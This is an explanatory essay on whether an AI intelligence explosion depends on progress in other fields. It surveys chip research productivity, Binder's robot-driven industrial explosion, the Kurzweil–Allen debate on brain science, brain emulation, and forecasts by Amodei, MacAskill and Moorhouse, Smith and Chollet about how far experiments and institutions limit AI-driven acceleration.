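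Electric power depends least on new discoveries but may require the most construction. Power stations, transmission lines and transformers are familiar technologies, but they take years to build, and a data centre can't use a new power station until it is connected to the grid. If AI's electricity use grew 2.5-fold a year, as spending on hardware has, it would reach Forethought's hundredfold increase in about five years. After that, AI's computing power could grow only as fast as the world's electricity supply, unless chips became more efficient.

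### Researchers and Moore's law

Moore's law has needed more and more research to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found that each doubling of transistors per chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, estimates the number of researchers working on chips by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers by the wages of highly educated workers. The number of researchers this money could have hired rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing by about 35 percent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year. Other ways of counting across the industry give a fall in productivity of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

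The same figures can also support the case for an intelligence explosion. Research effort doubled about every ten years and chip density about every two, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. In the terms of the previous section, r was about 5, far higher than most estimates for software. In a commentary republished in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the writer notes that twenty-five doublings since the early 1970s would have made chips about 32 million times as dense, and finds it unsurprising that the next doubling takes far more researchers than the first.

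Keeping Moore's law on schedule has required about 15 percent more research effort for each doubling of chip performance. If AI systems did the research, and each doubling allowed twice as many of them to run, the AI workforce would grow much faster than the effort required, and chip progress would speed up.

That calculation is too generous, because the money Bloom and colleagues counted also paid for laboratory equipment and materials. AI could do the thinking without providing test wafers or the machines to process them. Davidson and colleagues start from a similar historical figure, about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. They reduce it for this reason and because chips are getting closer to their physical limits, but still think the return is probably above one doubling. The spending figures also leave out some help from other sciences.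 Bloom and colleagues note that an idea from a separate branch of materials science could improve chips without appearing in the chip industry's research spending. If AI accelerated only the work done inside chip companies, those companies might run short of such ideas.

### What AI has contributed to chip design

AI systems already do some of this work. Genewein and colleagues list improvements to the circuits of production chips among the results that today's AI can achieve, although this takes a lot of computing power.

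The best-known claim concerns a chip's floorplan, the arrangement of its large blocks of circuitry. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI method could produce a floorplan in under six hours, and that its floorplans matched or beat those of human engineers on power use, speed and area. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method in 2023 and found that human experts and an optimisation technique from the 1980s often did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the preliminary training the method relies on and had used too little computing power. Because the two sides did not run the same experiment, the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

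Even if Google is right, faster floorplanning shortens only one step in chip design, and the factory still needs months to make the chips. Automated design therefore suits the quicker parts of the chip technology loop, and its success is little evidence of whether AI could find a replacement for silicon or extreme ultraviolet light.

### Robots and factories that build more of themselves

The chip production loop is part of a larger idea, the *industrial explosion*, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. This would accelerate economic growth, and it could happen without any acceleration in science. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the case in detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do, at a competitive cost, and that technology otherwise stays as it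 is.

Binder argues that labour limits growth today. Doubling the number of factories achieves little if nobody is available to work in them, so people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also produce their own workers, in the form of robots, most of the output could go into further expansion. The robots need not be expensive. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour paid at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

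Binder estimates the speed of growth using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one uses. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system could grow if it reinvested its output.

Binder estimates that physical output could double about every year. Even with construction delays, it would double in well under two years, and if the economy reinvested only half its output, the doubling time would be 20 months. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of total output.

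The start would be slower, since the world has few suitable robots and few machines for making them. Binder expects the electricity supply to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Chip factories would probably also take years to multiply. At one doubling a year, the 300,000-fold increase that Forethought thinks possible on Earth would take about 18 years. An industrial explosion would transform the world economy, but it would take much longer than the months that some people expect a software-driven intelligence explosion to take.

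The main objection is that some tasks may resist automation and hold up all the rest. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do them. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI could probably do the remaining tasks too. This argument works if workers are interchangeable, but less well for tasks like repairing a lithography machine, which most people would need years of training to do. A table of purchases between industries shows how much each industry spends on skilled labour, but not how long the skills take to learn.

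Another assumption is that AI able to do all remote work could control robots well enough to replace manual workers. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. The machines have lacked a good enough controller, which AI would supply. But Binder thinks current systems are not close to the general AI this requires, and the growth calculation cannot show when they will be.

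Mineral scarcity is a weaker objection. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so the economy could afford much more expensive ores. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could take its place.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the expansion but doubts it could stop it. A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, and Binder thinks an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. Chips may be an exception, because only a few countries make the most advanced ones and the machines that print them. Those countries could delay an industrial explosion elsewhere by refusing to sell either, at least until other countries learned to make their own.

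## The view that brain science and nanotechnology are needed to build it

Faster chips help only if people have the right software to run on them. Some writers think this software must come from studying the brain, because nobody will know how to write a program as capable as a person until scientists have worked out how people think. If these writers are right, an intelligence explosion could not start without a great deal of new biology.

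The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known optimistic case in 2005. In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves started from much the same premise but concluded that the singularity was a very long way off.

### Kurzweil's three revolutions

*So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Doctors would use genetics to switch off harmful genes, add new ones and grow replacement tissues. Engineers would use nanotechnology to build things molecule by molecule, including "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells. Kurzweil uses "robotics" to mean human-level AI.

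He divides the task of building such an AI into hardware and software. He estimates that a computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second to match all the regions of the brain. Supercomputers in 2005 performed 10^14, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^16 by 2020.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scanner resolution would double about every year, showing neurons and their connections in finer detail. Researchers would turn the scans into mathematical models, one region at a time. They already had models of a couple of dozen regions, and Kurzweil thought they would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI developers could then combine the brain's methods, such as its way of recognising patterns, with the strengths of computers, such as sharing knowledge instantly.

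Kurzweil expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s. He predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, when machines would be redesigning themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow.

In this account, the singularity requires brain science to start, while nanotechnology matters more for its effects. Kurzweil expected nanobots to scan the brain from inside its capillaries and expand human intelligence, and nanotechnology to make almost any product cheaply. Developers could build AI without most of this, but Kurzweil also thinks of the singularity as a merger of people with machines, which needs tools small enough to work inside the brain.

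### What he changed in 2024

Nearly twenty years later, Kurzweil kept both of his main dates in *The Singularity is Nearer*. The AI milestone is passing a strict version of the Turing test, in which a program has to convince people that it is human in a text conversation.

| | Forecast in 2005 | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics and medicine | Victory over most major diseases in the 2010s | Cures and longer healthy lives in the coming decade |
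| Nanotechnology | Mature in the 2020s | Maturing in the 2030s |
| Human-level AI | By the end of the 2020s | 2029 |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |

Genetics and nanotechnology are each about a decade behind schedule, but AI is not. This is some evidence against the view that AI depends on advances in the other two.

Kurzweil's explanation of progress in AI has also changed. In the new book's introduction, he credits the recent breakthroughs to new algorithms and very large amounts of data. He still sees a link with biology and, according to a Cato Institute review, compares today's neural networks to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which repeats a simple module of about 100 neurons. These modules learn patterns and organise themselves into hierarchies. The same review attributes the success of neural networks since the mid-2010s to cheaper computing power and training examples. Neural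 networks are also much older than the scans Kurzweil was counting on in 2005, so their resemblance to the neocortex doesn't show that his programme of reverse-engineering produced them.

Kurzweil writes that the singularity is on schedule, although computing has improved more slowly than he projected. In 2005 he said that the power of information technologies, including computing power per dollar, doubled about every year. At that rate, it would have grown 260,000-fold over 18 years. His new figure is about 11,200-fold, or one doubling every 16 months.

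### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves replied to Kurzweil in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' outline of the article, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

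Their main reason is what they call the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation in neural structure. In extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they add that major breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, between long periods of slow laboratory work. They therefore see no reason to expect brain science to accelerate as computer chips have.

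They thought duplication would face the same difficulty, because a scan shows the brain's parts but not how those parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and had not dealt with the arguments in the 2005 book. One of those arguments directly addresses the point about irregular breakthroughs. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas very accurately, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in it. Kurzweil thinks technology works the same way, with unpredictable projects adding up to a smooth trend.

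The comparison with a gas may not hold for brain science. A gas contains so many molecules that their differences average out, but a theory of the brain might depend on too few discoveries for that to happen. The neuroscientist David J. Linden accepts that brain data may be growing exponentially, but thinks our understanding of the brain is growing only linearly.

Some people who side with Kurzweil argue that the brain's basic design should be fairly simple, because the genome is too small to specify every connection separately. Critics reply that a brain also takes in a great deal of information from its surroundings as it develops, so a short genome does not guarantee a simple adult brain. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the rules by which a brain learns may be much simpler than the resulting brain.

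In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand, so the singularity could come without a theory of cognition.

Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves disagreed about how fast neuroscience advances, but they all expected AI to depend on it. Kurzweil wrote that people need to reverse-engineer the brain to understand the principles of human intelligence. Allen and Greaves wrote that nobody could create the software for a singularity without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They considered building the software from scratch, but thought AI research was far from succeeding and would meet the same complexity brake. A commenter in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* objected that Allen focused too much on copying human intelligence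 as a prerequisite.

### How to emulate a brain

Cannon's proposal resembles whole brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain as software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. An emulation also has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original.

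Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

Researchers would first record the activity of neurons in a living brain, to learn how the cells behave and to have something to check the model against. The rest of the process has five steps:

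1. **Preserve.** After death, chemists fix the tissue so that its structure survives. Technicians then cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick.
2. **Scan.** Electron microscopes photograph every slice in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. They reveal little about which molecules are present. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve the same details, can also label proteins.
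3. **Trace.** Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which.
4. **Model.** Neuroscientists write equations for how each neuron fires and how each synapse changes with experience. The connectome leaves many of the numbers in these equations open, so they have to come from recordings or from the molecules in each cell.
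5. **Run.** Engineers run the model on a computer and connect it to a real or simulated body, so that it has senses and can act.

For the last step, computing power may be easier to supply than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million operations per second. If human neurons took the same, a brain with 86 billion neurons would need between about 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations per second, not very far above Kurzweil's estimate. A single leading chip can do the calculations for a mouse brain, but a model of that brain would fill the memory of four to seven chips, and the connections between the chips would slow the simulation.

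None of this requires nanobots, since the detailed scanning happens after death. But nanotechnology might help record from living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to make recording every neuron in a mammal extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

### What researchers have mapped and simulated

By 2025, researchers had complete, corrected connectomes of a female fruit fly's brain and of a male's brain and nerve cord. They had also imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish several times and were still tracing the neurons.

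Maps of mammal brains are much less complete. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, and software has detected about 523 million synapses in it. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers have scanned a similar volume of human brain, less than a millionth of the whole, and fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

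The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was about $16,500 in today's money for the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. The images would take up at least two zettabytes, about 2,000 times as much as those of a mouse brain.

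Recordings of living brains are less complete than the maps. The most complete recordings of any animal capture about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain and 50 percent of the worm's neurons at once, usually too slowly to catch every signal. Researchers would therefore like to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, but they cannot yet do this.

Models based on the fly connectome have correctly predicted how some neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten features and found none that did well on all of them, and they do not claim that anyone has copied a fly into a computer. Most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and nobody knows which other biological details a faithful emulation needs.

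A simulated fly in a virtual body could look more complete than it is. If programmers built part of its walking or grooming into the body, the fly could still make those movements with a badly wrong brain model. To support a claim of emulation, researchers would have to show that the model also predicts neural activity it was not fitted to and reacts as a real fly does when they silence or stimulate particular neurons.

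By one estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff might speed it up considerably. But Kurzweil was wrong to forecast effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s, and Allen and Greaves were right to expect slow progress in understanding the brain.

### Language models as a test

Companies built large language models without a theory of how the brain produces thought, and neuroscientists had not developed one. They trained neural networks to predict text and then trained them further on particular tasks, using ideas from mathematics and computer science, very large amounts of data and a lot of trial and error. If human-level AI had depended on brain science, the lack of such a theory should have held AI up.

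By Anthropic's own figures, these systems now do a substantial part of its research and development. Allen and Greaves were too quick to dismiss the idea of building AI from scratch. AI Impacts had already noted that their article contained little evidence about the rate of progress in AI, and that slow progress toward a distant goal does not by itself rule out reaching it by a particular date.

Language models don't disprove the whole position, because they still fail at some research problems that experienced people can solve, and the missing abilities might require something from biology. But Allen and Greaves made a stronger claim, that a deep understanding of cognition was needed before anyone could build software that could start a singularity. Language models have come much closer to automating AI research than that claim would suggest.

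Aeroplanes are the usual comparison. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes an imaginary sceptic who points out that birds flap while flying machines use propellers and fixed wings, and that a diagram of bones and muscles may be too coarse to explain how a bird flies. Even if all of this were true, people could still build aeroplanes. Similarly, Allen and Greaves could be right that a wiring diagram is not enough to reproduce a brain, but wrong that AI developers need to reproduce one. The comparison doesn't show that machines will match people at everything, since aeroplanes can carry more than any bird but still cannot land on a twig.

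AI is now helping brain science more than people expected when they made the old argument. Much of the fall in the cost of connectomes came from AI that traces neurons automatically. If this continues, whole brain emulation may require good AI first.

### What brain research might still contribute

Neuroscience has contributed to AI. The first artificial neural networks were loose imitations of real neurons, and the designers of early image-recognition networks borrowed layered feature detectors from studies of the visual cortex. Good also drew on a theory of the brain for his ultraintelligent machine. These contributions were fairly small, since a rough idea of how neurons work was enough and developers found most later improvements by experiment. Still, without that rough idea, they might have tried neural networks much later.

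The best remaining argument for brain research is that people learn from far less data than language models do. The brain also seems to learn with much less computation, according to Forethought's comparison. Evolution has evidently produced a more efficient way to learn, and neuroscientists might discover how it works. If current methods stopped improving, that discovery could restart progress.

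The gap shows that a better method is possible, but AI researchers could find one without studying brains. Brain research could save them years, but it would be a prerequisite only if current methods stalled and all other ways of improving them failed, and so far there is little sign of either. A single useful principle would also be much easier to obtain than a complete emulation, and might come from studying a worm or a fly.

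Zanichelli and colleagues mention another reason some people want brain-like AI, the hope that a machine with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. That is a reason to prefer brain-like AI, but developers who don't share the preference can build other kinds.

### Improving human intelligence directly

The last of Vinge's four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, improving the human brain, requires biology by definition. Scientists would have to learn which genes, drugs or implants raise intelligence without doing harm, and by how much.

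This route would probably be slow. Children with altered genes would need about twenty years to grow up and join the research, so each generation would take far longer than it would for software. Drugs and implants could work in adults, but each improvement would still need testing on people.

Kurzweil doubts that biology can take intelligence very far. He estimates that the connections between neurons run at about 200 operations per second, at least a million times slower than electronics. He plans to connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud, and by the time people can do this, he expects the artificial part of the combined mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. The connection would need major advances in neuroscience and nanotechnology, but most of the added intelligence would be AI that somebody had already built.

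## The view that AI comes first and other sciences then set the pace

Kurzweil expected brain science to lead to human-level AI. Other writers expect AI research to produce very capable AI first, which then speeds up brain science and everything else. On this view, an intelligence explosion may start without any new discovery in other sciences. But a technological acceleration involves curing diseases, supplying energy and rebuilding industries, which depend on experiments, materials and people that don't speed up just because AI does.

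The main statement of this position is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who used to work in biology and neuroscience. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it would achieve in its first five to ten years.

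He rejects two extreme answers. One is that the geniuses would solve every scientific problem within days. The other is that they would add very little, because a shortage of data or the slowness of society already holds progress back.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its *marginal return*. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much and how soon being smarter would help with a particular task. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes what very low returns might look like, with everyone already having 100 PhDs checking every tiny decision and another AI chip earning less than it costs.

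Amodei lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, as do working with hardware and communicating with people. Scientists also have to run many experiments one after another, because each builds on the last. Developing a cure for cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time that greater intelligence cannot shorten.

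Intelligence is also of limited use without data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead, however good the data. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only ten days.

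People also impose limits through laws, habits and governments, and a well-behaved AI would respect those limits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both technologies work.

The last limit is physical law, which includes the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

Physical laws are permanent, but Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits in time, so he thinks they will hold it back most at first. For example, AI might develop tests on cells that replace experiments on animals, or help to reform clinical trials. He also thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine, because the same limits will apply to the improved systems.

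### A century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei's main forecast is that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He suggests this might bring reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He does not expect scientists to copy a human mind into a computer in that time, though he thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle.

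The forecast assumes that AI would do the whole job of a biologist, including inventing new methods and designing experiments for robots or people to carry out. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons:

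- The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches.
- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects often start small, with little money or support, so large budgets don't seem to be the main requirement.

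The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s researchers had noticed only strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. Experiments in the 2000s showed that these sequences were part of an immune system, and further laboratory work showed how that system cuts DNA. Better thinking might have prompted the experiments sooner, but researchers spent some of the 25 years on necessary laboratory work. Hindsight also makes it easy to see which neglected observation was worth pursuing.

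### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has kept the main elements of this picture. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks of AI, repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, January 2026) reports that Amodei was using that phrase to warn about national security.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he expected the effects of AI to be "extremely fast, but not instant". He described one exponential curve for what AI can do and another, somewhat later, for how far it has spread through the economy. Founderboat's (2026) summary of the interview quotes his example of polio, which people are still trying to eradicate 50 years after they got a vaccine. This is a change of emphasis from the 2024 essay, which stressed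 that people generally do use new medicines once they exist.

Patel suspected that talk of slow adoption was an excuse for AI that cannot yet do the work. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes much longer than an AI system to read the company's files and is a riskier choice than another copy of a proven system. Amodei replied that large companies were adopting Anthropic's coding tool much faster than they usually adopt new technology. He said they were still many months behind start-ups because they had to deal with lawyers, security checks and compliance rules. Both explanations could be partly right, and we cannot tell from adoption figures alone how much each one contributes.

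Amodei put the chance of having his country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent. His small remaining doubt about the technology was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR". He was almost certain that AI would learn to do these too. But his forecast for biology depends on such discoveries, so doubt about them matters more to that forecast than a similar doubt about coding would.

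### What a fixed delay does to the speed of a project

If a share s of a project's time is spent on steps that nobody can speed up, the whole project can go at most 1/s times as fast. For example, if a ten-year project includes two years of unavoidable waiting, s is 0.2, so the limit is five times as fast. Doing everything else a thousand times as fast would still leave a project of two years and three days, just short of that limit.

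A project can therefore go ten times as fast only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of its present time. But this limit applies to a single project with fixed methods. Scientists can run more projects at once, or find a new method that shortens the slow step and so reduces s.

Running many projects at once doesn't make any one of them faster, which explains why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require progress to be at least 100 times as fast on average. But if every discovery takes two years of laboratory work, scientists who start a thousand projects together will have no discoveries after one year and a thousand after two. They can run the projects together only if none depends on another's results, which Amodei thinks is the case for many major discoveries in biology, perhaps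 most.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They write that if AI had fitted the century after 1925 into a decade, people would have walked on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. They think an acceleration of this size is more likely than not once AI can do almost all the mental work in research, which they expect within two decades.

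MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of people, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as about 600 times as fast as human effort, because a 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400 percent, which is 600 times 4 percent. Since that ratio compares growth rates, AI effort could grow this fast and still contribute only a small part of the world's research.

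They then model the decade after AI research effort catches up with human effort, allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and equipment shortages.

| | Growth in research effort over the decade |
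|---|---|
| Needed if thinking were enough | About 600-fold |
| Needed with the allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative forecast | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive forecast | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative forecast assumes that AI research effort grows fivefold a year, with no further growth in training compute and no software feedback loop. A later passage puts this forecast at a ten-billion-fold increase, but growing fivefold a year for ten years gives an increase of about ten-million-fold. Even this increase is a thousand times more than they think necessary.

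MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why slow experiments would not cancel the gains. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They could also go back over old data and, in some fields, use simulations instead of physical tests. Companies would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories. Since overall progress is an average across fields, rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for no progress in medicine.

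That last reason makes the forecast easier to fulfil but less important. Most people would not notice a century of progress in mathematics if doctors still treated the same diseases with the same drugs. To transform health, energy and industry, AI would have to accelerate the fields that rely on experiments, and the average doesn't show whether it would.

The tenfold allowance is also a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for slow experiments. Once a project reaches its maximum speed of 1/s, more thinking doesn't make it faster. The thousandfold margin protects the forecast if MacAskill and Moorhouse have underestimated how much thinking research needs, but not if thinking and experiments are strict complements.

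Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation could keep even superhuman AI from accelerating technology much. They add that AI may also be slower to acquire the necessary skill in fields such as biology, where it may have to learn from real-world results that are slow to arrive, expensive and full of errors.

### More researchers

In October 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion that AI removes an older limit on science, the number of people able to do it. Universities can train more scientists, but the most talented people tend to go into research first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. Smith cites a 2024 estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research has lowered average ability by 37 to 53 percent. If they are right, this decline accounts for part of the long fall in research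 productivity, and AI could reverse that part, since a company can run a thousand copies of its best system.

Training scientists is also slow. They spend decades learning what others have discovered, and by the time they reach the edge of their field they may have stopped having original ideas. AI systems can quickly absorb the literature of many fields and notice when a method from one would solve a problem in another.

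Smith gives an example from OpenAI, in which thousands of AI agents examined data on how disrupting different genes affects cells across the mouse brain. OpenAI's researchers estimated that people doing the same analysis one gene at a time would have needed between several months and a year. The agents reproduced earlier findings and suggested new leads on brain disease, which biologists still have to test in the laboratory. This is an impressive but incomplete example of faster science, because it gives laboratories better leads to test but doesn't speed up the testing.

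The same difficulty affects Smith's claim that AI will almost eliminate the "theory bottleneck", the time scientists take to explain a new result. By his own account, theory is typically the shorter part of the cycle of theory and experiment. Watson and Crick needed only about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. Faster theory would help, but most of the cycle would remain. Smith's argument about numbers is stronger, because many more researchers could work on many more questions at once. He accepts that science may still need people for some essential task, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking. He would bet against that need lasting much longer, but thinks it might.

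Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises the related objection that current AI is very good at predicting within an existing theory, but science sometimes needs a new one. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations, which also implied that radio waves exist. A system trained only to predict the measurements of the time might have done so perfectly without ever suggesting radio waves. This is a fair criticism of systems built for prediction, but it weakens Amodei's forecast less, because that forecast depends mostly on new tools and techniques.

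Some evidence suggests that AI already makes scientists more productive. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which scientists who used AI published about 30 percent more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who didn't, with no loss of quality. But published papers are a poor measure of discovery, and a 30 percent gain is far smaller than a tenfold one.

### Objections from both sides

Some people think experiments would limit progress much more than Amodei, Smith, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow. A thousand projects can run at once only if there are enough laboratories, instruments, animals and technicians. 80,000 Hours expects digital scientists to face this shortage quickly, and thinks an intelligence explosion without robots would die down once disembodied intelligence had no more useful work to do. Robots could build and staff more laboratories, but then science would have to wait for an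 industrial explosion, which would take years.

More laboratories would not do much to speed up a long chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before. If a treatment requires ten such steps and each takes a year, it will take at least ten years, however many laboratories there are. Amodei may be right that most major discoveries are independent of one another, but turning one of them into a treatment requires a chain of dependent steps.

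The opposite objection is that superhuman planners would find ways around most of these limits. Amodei describes AI a little better than the best human scientists, but an intelligence explosion might produce systems far beyond that. Even if some delays remained, cutting unavoidable waiting from 20 percent of a project's present length to 2 percent would raise its maximum speedup from 5-fold to 50-fold. Such systems might do this by testing many ideas in one experiment, using cells that grow faster, or inventing instruments that give results in hours instead of weeks. Nobody has shown that any particular delay is impossible to shorten, except where physical law sets the limit.

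This is a good reason not to treat today's delays as permanent, but it doesn't show that AI could shorten them quickly. When several theories fit all the existing data, even a perfect reasoner needs a new measurement to choose between them. Scientists also have to check a new shortcut against the slow method it replaces. Suppose AI invented a blood test meant to show within a month whether a drug slows ageing. Researchers would have to compare the test's predictions with how people actually age. They could do some of this with stored blood samples and old medical records, but none of those would come from people who had taken a new kind of drug, so the first such drugs would still need years of observation.

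## The view that all of science and society must move together

Before a drug that has passed every trial can help patients, a factory must make it, an insurer must pay for it and doctors must change what they prescribe. Some writers generalise from cases like this, arguing that progress is the work of a whole civilisation and no single field can get far ahead of the others for long. On this view, social life can be transformed only if many sciences, industries and institutions change together, and technology can keep accelerating only if they do. A few writers say the same about an intelligence explosion, because AI research also depends on tools, money and other people.

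### Intelligence as part of a larger system

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, makes the boldest claim in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (Chollet, 2017). He argues that no mind is intelligent on its own. A human brain is built for a body with hands and eyes, and would probably be helpless in the body of an octopus. Children who grow up without human company never learn to speak. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago could not read and had few hard problems to practise on. People keep most of their abilities outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions, so it takes a civilisation to design an AI system. Chollet concludes that a superhuman AI could not design its successor alone, any more than a person could.

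Chollet's other argument is historical. Science already improves itself, since each discovery gives later researchers better instruments and theories. Yet he thinks it advances at a steady pace, and that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. His explanation, in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, is that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

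Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, tried to show this with a simulation. He gave an imaginary field 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers took turns, and each chose the most valuable set of discoveries they could make with 100 points of effort. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. A self-improving AI system would face the same decline. Each discovery would speed up the next, but later discoveries would be worth less, and progress would almost stop unless the system's resources grew exponentially.

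The decline follows from assuming that the field has a fixed list of discoveries and that everyone takes the best ones first. Chollet accepts that progress could speed up for a while if the list of big discoveries were long enough. An intelligence explosion requires only such a temporary speed-up. His numbers are random, so they are not evidence of how long the list is.

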